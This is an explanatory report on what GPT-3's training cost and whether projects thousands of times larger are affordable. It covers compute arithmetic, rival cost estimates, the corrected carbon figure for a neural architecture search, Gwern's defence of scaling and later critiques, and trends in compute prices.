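# Whether machine learning research can afford projects costing thousands of times as much as GPT-3

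## What GPT-3 cost and how to price a larger project

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since the late 2010s, much of the field's progress has come from scaling, which means using larger models, more training data and more compute (the computing work or capacity used to train, study or run models). The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI published in May 2020. By most accounts, training it cost about $5 million.

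Critics of scaling argued that machine learning could not afford to go far beyond GPT-3 and would do better with low-resource methods, which try to get useful results from little compute, little data or small models. Defenders replied that a few million dollars is a small sum by the standards of science and industry, and that chips and algorithms would keep improving. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern mocked the critics' worry by asking whether machine learning can afford projects that cost more than a ten-thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Gwern thought that a model with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and perhaps $10 million to $100 million even without any technical improvement, and expected developers to go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3.

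A project a thousand times as expensive as GPT-3 would cost billions of dollars. How many billions depends on GPT-3's own cost, and published estimates of that differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they cover different things.

### What training a language model involves

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes these probabilities from a very large set of stored numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next stretch.

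*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse model (one that uses every parameter to process every token). It was trained on 300 billion tokens, about four fifths of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. GPT-3 could do a new task from a few examples typed before the question, without further training. With such examples, it scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, 18 points above the previous best. Prediction error also kept falling along nearly the same curve that smaller models had followed, over a further hundredfold increase in compute, which is why the paper set off an argument about much larger projects.

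Compute accounts for most of the cost of a training run like GPT-3's. Nobody had to label the text by hand, and the filtered web data came to only 570 gigabytes. Training, however, used part of a large Microsoft cluster of V100s, which are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that perform many multiplications in parallel. A bug in the filtering left some test questions in the training data, and Brown and colleagues report that the cost of training made it infeasible to retrain the model, so they measured the effect of the leak instead.

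### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For models of GPT-3's type there is a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations needed to train the model on one token. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, as Brown and colleagues explain, the computer has to calculate the effects of both the parameters and the intermediate results, and each calculation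 takes about as much computation as a forward pass. This adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

With GPT-3's exact parameter count the rule gives

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Researchers also write this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need 3,640 days for the job, or about ten years.

The rule omits most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues put that step at usually less than 10% of the total. Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for the missing term, which comes to about 1.4% of the forward pass with GPT-3's published dimensions (96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, reading 2,048 tokens at a time). Studies also differ in which parameters they count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling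 Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study of scaling included them. This choice can distort results for small models, but in GPT-3 the table holds well under 1% of the parameters.

So the compute figure is probably accurate to within a few per cent. The rule is still in use. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* calls it the common approximation, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) counts two operations per parameter for the forward pass of a large model and four for the backward pass. Most of the uncertainty about GPT-3's price comes from converting operations into dollars.

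### From operations to dollars

OpenAI did not publish what GPT-3 cost. The usual estimate comes from a three-step calculation by Chuan Li in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs.

1. Assume that one V100 performs 28 trillion FLOP per second.
2. Divide 3.14 × 10²³ by that speed. The answer is 11.2 billion seconds, or about 355 years of work for a single chip.
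3. Turn the years into hours, about 3.1 million of them, and multiply by $1.50, Lambda's hourly price for a V100. The result is $4.66 million, which Li gives as $4.6 million.

In theory, the rent is the same whether one chip runs for 355 years or 4,000 chips run for a month. The hourly price was the lowest Li could find, the rate for a three-year reservation, so the estimate was bound to be low.

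The weak point of Li's estimate is the assumed chip speed. Li took the V100's theoretical speed for 32-bit numbers, 14 trillion FLOP per second, and doubled it because training can use 16-bit numbers. The chip also has special circuits for machine learning, with a peak of 112 trillion in Li's figures, but Li doubted that a real training run would get close to that. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of training, instead assumed the full peak speed of the fastest V100, 130 trillion. At that speed, the same 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP takes 27,956 chip-days, or 77 chip-years. That would cost about $1 million at $1.50 an hour, and the difference from Li's price is due entirely to the assumed speed.

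Energy data suggest that Li's assumption about chip speed is much closer to the truth than the peak figure. *Carbontracker* estimated from its assumptions that training GPT-3 took about 189 megawatt-hours. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which used OpenAI's own measurements of chip speed and power, reports 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much. A chip cannot draw seven times its rated power for months, so the chips must have run for far longer than the peak speed would imply. If the whole gap came from speed, the V100s averaged about 19 trillion FLOP per second, and Li's method would give a cost of just under $7 million. This speed and cost are rough, since the two papers may count the power used by chips and buildings differently.

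A more detailed estimate from 2022 is higher. It puts the final training run, which produced the released model, at $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million), and all compute for the project, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, at $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). The method starts from the rental price of the chips, adjusts for discounts and for the share of peak speed that training achieves, and then multiplies by about three (anywhere from two to five) to cover compute used outside the final run. That multiplier is based more on judgement and one expert's opinion than on records, which helps explain the wide interval for the total.

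Li's figure of $4.6 million falls just below the interval for the final run. The rest of this report still uses it as the price of GPT-3, because it is the common reference and anyone can check it with a calculator, but it is best treated as a low figure.

### Four sums that go by the name of cost

The quoted "cost" of a model can mean the rent for its final training run, the wear on equipment the developer owns, the whole research effort, or the purchase of the machines. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers all four and shows how much they differ.

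The rental price of the final run is chip-hours multiplied by an hourly rate, as in Li's calculation. Outsiders can compute it for many models with little inside information, and it is the natural measure for comparing models or years. It tends to overstate what large developers pay, because they mostly own their chips or rent them under private contracts. For the models that Cottier and colleagues priced, rental estimates were on average about twice as high as estimates based on the cost of ownership.

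A developer that owns its chips still has them after the run, so the amortised cost includes only the value the equipment loses during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues start from the purchase price of chips, servers and network and assume that the equipment loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips offer more for the money. They then count the share of that loss that falls within the run. For GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, they estimate $40 million. The amortised cost is the right figure for what a run uses up, for instance when a company weighs a run against the revenue it may bring. The estimate for a single model is accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

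Two known bills do not clearly favour either method of estimating costs. Meta's team behind OPT-175B, a replication of GPT-3, logged 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues had estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from ownership. BLOOM, a model of similar size, ran on a public grant of about €3 million. Its final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million, between the ownership estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million.

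The research programme is wider than either of these and includes the smaller models that a team trains to test its ideas, failed runs, later evaluation and fine-tuning, and staff. For compute alone, Cottier and colleagues put the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the largest one, not counting failed runs or unpublished experiments. The developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the largest run. Researchers' and engineers' pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the amortised development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined, while energy made up 2% to 6%. The programme's total cost is the relevant figure for estimating what it takes to create a model from scratch or what a research budget must cover.

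The last way to price a project is by what the machines cost to buy. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. This excludes the building and its other infrastructure. The purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer would need and how much an owner stands to lose if the project fails. It is a poor measure of what one model cost, since the same machines go on to train others.

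Estimates of what GPT-3's whole research programme cost differ by a factor of about twelve. The 2022 estimate was $49 million, while Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost at $4 million, less than Li's price for the final run alone. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Renting hardware usually costs twice as much as owning it, and the 2022 estimate multiplied the cost of the final run by three, while the later one multiplied it by 2.2. Together these explain a factor of a little under three. The rest must come from inputs such as chip speed and discounts, but OpenAI has published too little about these to settle the matter. The $49 million figure is more comparable to a later company's rental bills because it starts from rental prices, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

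### Multiples of the reference price

The table's prices for larger projects are multiples of the $4.6 million base price. The middle column gives the price of a final training run alone, which is also what the base price covers. The last column adds experiments and failed runs, using the median ratio of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues. Neither column includes staff costs.

| Multiple of GPT-3 | Final training run | All compute for the project |
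|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.6 million | $10 million |
| 100 | $460 million | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 | $4.6 billion | $10 billion |
| 3,000 | $13.8 billion | $30 billion |
| 10,000 | $46 billion | $101 billion |

The row at 3,000 is a convenient test case because it is far beyond what critics in 2020 thought reasonable but still small enough to compare with the budgets of real institutions. The $13.8 billion is the rental price of one final training run. The whole programme would need about $30 billion of compute, or between $17 billion and $55 billion if it costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. If $13.8 billion had to cover the experiments as well, about $6.3 billion would remain for the final run, which is nearly 1,400 times the cost of GPT-3's.

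Buying the machines for such a run would cost much more than renting them. Half the rental price is a rough estimate of the amortised cost, and for GPT-4 the hardware cost about twenty times the amortised cost of the run. At that ratio, the hardware would cost nearly $140 billion. The ratio depends heavily on how long the run lasts, since a run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips. A developer short of capital could therefore buy fewer chips and accept a longer run.

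The dollar amounts are more certain than the multiples. If GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, then $13.8 billion is 1,150 times as much, not 3,000 times. The difference matters when using the multiple to predict how much better the resulting model would be, but not when judging whether a government could pay for the project, which would cost $13.8 billion either way.

A thousandfold budget buys a thousand times the compute only if prices stay the same. At Li's rate, one dollar bought about 67 million billion FLOP, so $13.8 billion would have bought about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 3,000 times what GPT-3 used. If chips improve until a dollar buys four times as much, the same $13.8 billion will pay for 12,000 times GPT-3's compute, and 3,000 times will cost only $3.45 billion. Prices have already fallen. Meta's team logged $1.98 million for OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, which is less than half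 of what Li had calculated two years earlier using the cheapest rental price available. Using 2020 prices for a later project therefore overstates the cost of a given amount of compute and understates how much compute a given budget can buy.

### Comparing like with like

The most common mistake with these figures is to compare a company's entire research programme with GPT-3's final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute and cost of AI systems, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. This covers experiments, generating training data and all training runs, but not serving customers, which press reports cited by Epoch AI put at a further $1.8 billion. The $5 billion is about 1,090 times the reference price for GPT-3's final run. Because that ratio compares a year of research compute with a single run, it does not show that OpenAI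 had already carried out a project a thousand times as expensive as GPT-3.

OpenAI's $5 billion of spending in 2024 was about 100 times the $49 million estimate for all of GPT-3's compute. Comparing it with the $4.6 million figure overstates the growth, because only the $5 billion includes experiments. This matters a great deal because final runs are a small part of research compute. Epoch AI finds that they took a minority of it at OpenAI and also at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public.

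Even the figure of 100 somewhat overstates the growth, because the $49 million covers one model, while the $5 billion covers everything that a company with many models did in a year. A strict comparison would use all of OpenAI's research compute in 2020, which must have been larger than the part that went into GPT-3, so the ratio would be lower.

A cost ratio should compare one final run with another, or one whole programme with another, and both costs should assume either rented or owned hardware. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost over the whole of development at $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4, which is a fair comparison by this rule. The cost grew about 22 times in roughly three years. That is far less than a thousandfold increase, though projecting the same growth forward in 2023 would soon have given very large sums.

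The $13.8 billion project should likewise be compared with another developer's final training run at rental prices. A company's compute for a whole year, such as the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to for 2026 according to Epoch AI, should be compared with the $30 billion figure, which includes experiments. Even that comparison assumes that the company would put most of a year's compute into a single model.

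## The objection that scaling is too expensive, and the first replies

Complaints about GPT-3's price came with complaints about its results. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that readers had scoffed at the "colossal waste" of training a model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, for moderate gains in test scores. Calling such a project too expensive may mean that nobody can pay for it, that only a few firms can, that it uses too much energy, or that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others, and may even support them.

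### What would refute each claim

The claim that nobody will be able to pay is the easiest to test, because a single funded project of the disputed size would refute it. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) quotes a warning that training a hypothetical future model would cost $100 billion, about 22,000 times the reference price of GPT-3, and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Such a forecast fails if the price falls before anyone has to pay it, or if somebody pays. A large budget alone is weaker evidence, because a company can keep paying only if it earns the money back or finds investors who expect it to.

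Large projects still go ahead if only a few firms can pay for them. Citing a giant company's budget therefore answers the worry that nobody can pay, but confirms the worry that only a few firms can. Refuting that second worry would require many independent organisations, including public ones, to train models of comparable size, or the price to fall so steeply that they soon could. Access to finished models is at best a partial answer, because a researcher who can only send questions to a model cannot study how training formed it.

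Whether the energy use is too high depends on the kilowatt-hours used, the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour, and a judgement about what the model is worth. Dollar cost is a poor guide to this, because energy is only a small part of the cost of developing a large model. A critic would have to give up the claim that the energy use is too high if the measured emissions were small compared with those of other ways to get the same benefit, or small enough for the benefit to outweigh them. *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) sets a higher standard. It calls for an "extremely well argued case" for deploying large language models at all, and for the public to decide, preferably without the AI industry, whether the benefits are worth it. No efficiency figure could meet that standard on its own. However, the paper bases its low estimate of the benefits on the assertion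 that people use these models largely for misinformation, surveillance and the creation of desires, and its conclusion cites only one work for this.

The opportunity cost objection, that the money would yield more elsewhere, is the hardest to test. A critic has to estimate what the next dollar would buy in scaling and in its best alternative use, then find some way to weigh, say, a better chatbot against a better medical forecast. It also matters whose money it is, because a public agency choosing between grants faces the trade-off directly, while a company that cancels a $13.8 billion training run is more likely to keep the money or pay a dividend than to give it to university laboratories.

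Critics often went on to conclude that research should favour low-resource methods. That conclusion also requires that these methods can reach the same results for less, or reach different results that are worth more per dollar. Even if nobody could pay for the $13.8 billion run, it would not follow that a cheap method could produce an equivalent model. If no government could afford a larger particle accelerator, physicists would not expect to find the same particles with tabletop equipment. The same premise is needed if the objection is that only a few firms can pay or that the emissions are too high. The claim about opportunity cost already includes it when "elsewhere" means low-resource research, so whoever makes that claim has to show what those methods can do.

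### The papers behind the objection

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) wrote *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* to tell researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, how much their models cost and how much carbon dioxide they emit. They ran several models for up to a day each on their own GPUs and sampled the power draw. They extrapolated total electricity use from such readings, using the training times and numbers of chips that the developers had published, and added 58% for cooling and other overheads, the world average for data centres. They then converted the electricity into carbon dioxide emissions at the average American rate.

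By this method, training BERT, a language model from Google, cost between $3,751 and $12,571 in rented computing and emitted 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, somewhat less than one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. GPT-2 cost at most $43,008, less than a hundredth of the reference price of GPT-3. The largest entry by far was a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate models to find a better design. Strubell and colleagues estimated that it cost up to $3.2 million and emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average cars emit over their lifetimes.

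They also went through the complete logs of one of their own projects, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours and cost $52 to $175. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, and renting the computing for them would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Development used 2,000 times as much computing as one training run. For the large models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the median ratio was 2.2. Researchers can afford to retrain a small model thousands of times, but not a large one, so multiplying GPT-3's training cost by the ratio from this project would greatly overestimate the cost of developing it.

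Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training times and to say how much a model's results depend on its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. They asked funding agencies to build shared computing centres for academics. They also wanted more work on efficient hardware and algorithms, including search methods that try fewer settings than the usual exhaustive grid. None of these recommendations was to stop training large models. Their main worry was that researchers with good ideas but no access to large computers would have to work on something else.

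Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave a general account of where the cost of a result comes from:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

R is the research result, E the compute needed to process one example, D the number of examples in the training data, and H the number of experiments with different hyperparameters. Because E, D and H are multiplied together, doubling all three makes the result eight times as expensive. For a language model, E times D is the compute of a single training run, and H accounts for the experiments not included in the price of the final run. Schwartz and colleagues call the formula a simplification. It ignores repeated passes over the data and assumes that every experiment uses the same amount of compute. The second assumption is badly wrong when developers test ideas on small models before a single large run.

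They used "Red AI" for research that gets better scores by using more compute, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without using more compute. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed at accuracy. At the two more experimental conferences, only 10% and 20% argued for a gain in efficiency. They proposed publishing an operation count with every result. Carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, but the number of operations is the same wherever and whenever someone runs the program. The count leaves out memory use, however, and two implementations of the same model can need different amounts of work.

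Schwartz and colleagues described Red AI as valuable and accepted that larger investments were still improving results, though at a falling rate. They objected to its dominance, and wanted an "inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write papers that the best conferences would accept. Their survey supports their complaint about what researchers chose to work on, but it doesn't show that moving money to efficiency research would have produced more.

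*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) included cost in a wider critique of language models. It recommended weighing environmental and financial costs first, checking before development whether a planned approach fits the research goals, and encouraging research directions other than ever larger models. Course slides from UC Davis list research opportunity costs among the paper's main points. These costs can be high even where compute is cheap, because people who spend their careers on language models are not working on other things.

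### How the architecture search came to be mis-costed

The largest number in the table by Strubell and colleagues was wrong. The search they priced had produced the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer, the type of network on which GPT-3 is also built. Google's program had trained about 15,000 candidates, most of them only briefly, for a total of 979 million training steps. To get from steps to hours, Strubell and colleagues used the published speed of the large standard Transformer, which took 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2016:

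979 million steps × (84 hours ÷ 300,000 steps) ≈ 274,000 hours on eight chips

At roughly 0.29 pounds of carbon dioxide per chip-hour, this gives the 626,155 pounds.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* explained that Google's researchers had run the search on a small stand-in task, not on the large model, and had scaled up only the winners to save time and money. The stand-in used a smaller Transformer, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and an eighth as much data per step, which cut it by another factor of eight, for a combined reduction of about 18.7 times. Correcting for this and keeping every other assumption lowers the search's estimated emissions from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

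The actual search emitted even less. Google ran it on its own machine learning chips (TPUs), which did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the P100s in the estimate. The data centre in Georgia used 10% extra energy for overheads instead of 58%, though the local grid was slightly dirtier than the American average. The total was 3.2 tonnes, or about three passengers' shares of a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

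The published estimate was thus 88 times Google's actual emissions, and people often give that as the size of the error. The mistake about the experiment accounts for a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of almost five arose because Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on common GPUs in an average American data centre, and Google used better equipment.

A careful reader could have found the mistake in the original table, which had a second row for the same search on TPUs. That row gives 32,623 chip-hours and a rental cost of $44,055 to $146,848. The GPU row implies about 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times as many, although a TPU ran the large Transformer only 4.3 times as fast as a P100. The TPU row was calculated from the small model's training speed and almost exactly matches the machine time that Google's team later reported. Strubell and colleagues could not calculate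 emissions for the TPU search because there was no public information on TPU power use, so they took their carbon figure from the faulty GPU row. The cost they gave in the text, at least $150,000 for an improvement of 0.1 points on a standard translation score, came from the TPU row.

Most of the people who made the correction worked for Google, and they included everyone who had run the search. They had an obvious interest in a low figure, but they published every factor, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. They also admitted that their colleagues' paper had scattered the necessary details over several sections.

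They also corrected press reports that had counted the search's emissions as part of training a single model. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and can then reuse the design. Using the Evolved Transformer to train Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times the emissions from the search that had been the standard example of waste.

### What the correction leaves standing

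The mistake does not affect the other entries in the table or the study of project logs. Real training runs also soon exceeded the inflated figure. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports that training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the 284 tonnes wrongly attributed to the search. That is about as much as a passenger jet emits in three round trips between San Francisco and New York. The figure excludes emissions from manufacturing the chips.

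At GPT-3's efficiency, a training run with 3,000 times the compute would use roughly 3.9 terawatt-hours of electricity, almost a third of what all of Google used in 2019. It would emit about 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.2% of the 940 million tonnes that aviation emitted in 2018. That is a lot for one model, but far less than a polluting industry emits, unless many developers do the same or using the model takes much more energy than training it.

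Such a project would use newer hardware than was available in 2020. Patterson and colleagues compare GPT-3 with GLaM, a more accurate model that Google released 18 months later. GLaM has seven times as many parameters but uses only 8% of them for each token. Training it took 2.8 times less energy and emitted about 14 times less carbon, partly because Google used a much cleaner power supply in Oklahoma. Patterson and colleagues predicted from examples like this that total emissions from machine learning training would level off and then shrink if the whole field chose efficient models, chips, data centres and locations.

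Their evidence for the field as a whole was thin. It came from one company, where machine learning took 10% to 15% of all energy during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. The company's total energy use was growing, so a steady share still meant that machine learning used more, and all three weeks came before the boom in chatbots. The comparison with GLaM is better evidence for a narrower point, that the energy needed to reach a given quality can fall quickly. A forecast that simply multiplies GPT-3's footprint will therefore be too high.

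The critics and Google's team largely agreed that only a few can pay for this kind of research. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* accepts that expensive training excludes many researchers, and treats that as a reason to develop cheaper methods. It also supports the call to publish energy use and reward efficiency. Correcting a carbon figure could not settle whether the objection about opportunity cost was right.

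### Gwern's reply

Gwern's 2020 reply, one dense paragraph and several footnotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, mixes arguments with mockery. In the best-known part, Gwern jokingly counts costs in "milli-Manhattan-Projects" and mocks researchers who find it absurd to spend up to ten of them on a model a hundred times larger.

The joke relies on a comparison of budgets. A sum that is shocking in one field can be ordinary for the institutions that pay for large science. Gwern mentions IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose final version reputedly cost more than $5 million in 1997, and the Large Hadron Collider, which cost over $9 billion. This comparison is a real argument against the claim that nobody can pay, provided that somebody is willing to fund AI the way particle physics is funded. It does not show that the money would be well spent, since expensive projects can fail. Gwern complains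 that the fusion project ITER has used up thousands of times as much money as GPT-3 and mostly failed. The joke also weakens as the sums grow. The Manhattan Project cost about $28 billion by the inflation-adjusted figure on Gwern's page, so a $13.8 billion run would cost nearly half as much.

Gwern's sharper argument is that the rival methods are cheap because they do not work. A footnote illustrates this with a customer who tells a butcher that the shop across the street sells meat for a tenth of the price. The other shop has none in stock, and the butcher answers that his meat costs the same when he has none. If the argument is right, it is decisive, because critics who recommend low-resource methods must assume that those methods work. But it requires that no cheap method can reach the results people want from large models, which Gwern asserts without testing. A low-resource method that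 matched a large model on the same tasks, without having borrowed from one, would refute it. Many tasks also do not need a large model.

Gwern also argues that it is easier to make something efficient after it exists than before. Developers can distill a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, and the smaller model sometimes needs only a hundredth of the resources. They can also remove parts of the large model one at a time to see which ones matter. Gwern's best example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. After finishing it, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the old one. OpenAI could not have started with that design, because it arrived at it during the first, expensive run.

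This justifies building large models first only if the savings depend on the large model. They do in distillation and in OpenAI Five. They do not in the Evolved Transformer, because its designers found the more efficient network by training small models, and the saving came later, when Google built a bigger one. Somebody also still has to pay the full price the first time, so the argument doesn't address the worry that only a few firms can afford to.

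Another footnote points out that one general model can replace hundreds of specialised ones, each with its own researchers, data and training runs. In the project logs of Strubell and colleagues, computing cost $103,000 to $350,000 per project, so GPT-3's reference price would have paid for roughly 13 to 45 such specialised models. The general model is cheaper if it does the work of more than that number well enough, and if the cost of running it does not use up the savings.

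Gwern's remark about carbon is also an argument that counting emissions without benefits is like making scissors with one blade. This is fair, but it means defenders of scaling must estimate the benefits too, which Gwern does not do there. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* attempted this for a Google translation model. Training the model emitted 4.3 tonnes, which, divided among a possible two billion users, is less per person than the emissions of one text message. The estimate covers only training and assumes that all of those people benefit.

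The rest of Gwern's reply is ridicule. He imagines a field limited to work that an "impoverished goatherder" could do on an old laptop with solar panels, and jokes that green AI is green with envy. But Schwartz and colleagues had asked only that work on a laptop remain a respectable option alongside large projects. The joke about envy concerns the critics' motives and doesn't show that they are wrong about costs.

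### The objection since 2025

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) now grant that scale is useful in some cases and has raised scores on many tests. They object that the field gives scale too much attention and undervalues other research.

Unlike most earlier critics, they offer evidence about what cheap methods can do. In a study that predicted how epilepsy patients would fare after surgery, a simple statistical formula did as well as deep learning. On the kind of tables that businesses keep, methods based on decision trees made better predictions than neural networks and ran faster. A robot that learned household jobs such as serving dishes used an image network with 11 million parameters, which takes up 22 megabytes. These examples show that cheap methods can do useful work, but none of them can replace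 a system that translates, writes and answers questions without special training, which is what GPT-3's developers had paid for. The examples justify using cheap methods for narrow, well-defined tasks, but they don't settle whether general models are worth their cost.

Varoquaux and colleagues focus on the energy used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries, rather than for training. They cite Google's figure that inference took 60% of the energy it used for AI. They estimate that with ChatGPT's 10 million users a day, inference would have used more energy than training within a few weeks. General-purpose models also use more energy per query than models built for one task, which counts against the saving that Gwern expected from replacing many models with one.

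Varoquaux and colleagues doubt that efficiency will solve the problem. When a widely useful technology becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Their example is AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network. It showed that a few GPUs could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and its successors used far more GPUs. They add that Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would miss their sustainability targets because of AI's energy demands. This counts against the optimistic forecast by Patterson and colleagues, although that forecast covered only training and assumed that everyone would adopt the best practices.

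The rebound effect is also a problem for the critics' own remedy. If cheaper training leads more people to train models, the efficiency research that *Green AI* called for may both widen access and raise total energy use. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* noted this possibility and judged it a better risk than staying with inefficient models. Someone who mainly wants wider participation can accept that risk, but lowering emissions would also require a limit on total energy use.

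Varoquaux and colleagues also argue that large models don't make economic sense, citing an estimated loss of $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. But a company can lose money in a given year and still find funding for its next project. The same paper reports that OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $100 billion in infrastructure, and that three cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. This evidence is much more consistent with a few firms being able to pay for such projects than with none being able to.

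Their proposals are modest, and a developer could accept all of them and still spend $13.8 billion on a training run. Reviewers should value work on small systems and stop asking for experiments more expensive than those already in a paper. Authors should compare large models with simpler ones and report compute, energy and memory. The field should count the same performance at a lower cost as an advance, just as it does better performance at a higher cost. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that scaling should not be the default, but should not be discouraged in every case either.

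## Projecting the price of computing

The price of a fixed training run falls as chips improve. If a dollar buys a share g more compute each year than the year before, then

price after t years = price today ÷ (1 + g)ᵗ

If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a steady 30% a year, the run that costs $13.8 billion at 2020 prices would cost 13.8 ÷ 1.3⁶, or about $2.9 billion, in 2026. This formula keeps the number of operations fixed, so it leaves out algorithmic progress, which reduces the operations needed for a given result.

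The projected cost depends heavily on g. After six years, the run would still cost $6 billion if g were 15% a year, but $1.2 billion if it were 50%. Published rates are also easy to misread, because some studies report how fast the price of an operation falls and others how fast compute per dollar grows. If the price falls by 30% a year, the run would cost $1.6 billion after six years, compared with $2.9 billion if compute per dollar grows by 30% a year.

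### What goes into the rate

Purchase prices move more slowly than rents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of the time, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. An index cited in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) shows its hourly rent falling much faster for a while, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Rent also covers electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and it varies with each month's demand for chips. Purchase prices are therefore better for measuring a long trend, but rents determine what a developer without its own machines pays.

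Most studies use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet because it is available for every chip. Training reaches only a fraction of that speed. If the fraction stays constant, using peak speed affects the estimated price of a run but not the trend. But the fraction may well change, since better software raises it and slow memory lowers it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which numbers move between memory and chip) per dollar grew by only 7.8%. Computing limited by memory bandwidth gets cheaper at a rate closer to the second.

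The number format makes the largest difference. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every chip at 32 bits, which keeps the comparison consistent but misses the faster formats that developers train in. A series that switches to a shorter format whenever one appears overstates progress, because it counts the added speed but ignores the lost precision.

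The price of computing may cover only the chip, or also the server around it, the network, the building and the power. A chip-only price series measures how fast chips improve, but it will overstate how fast training gets cheaper if the other parts improve more slowly.

### The published trends

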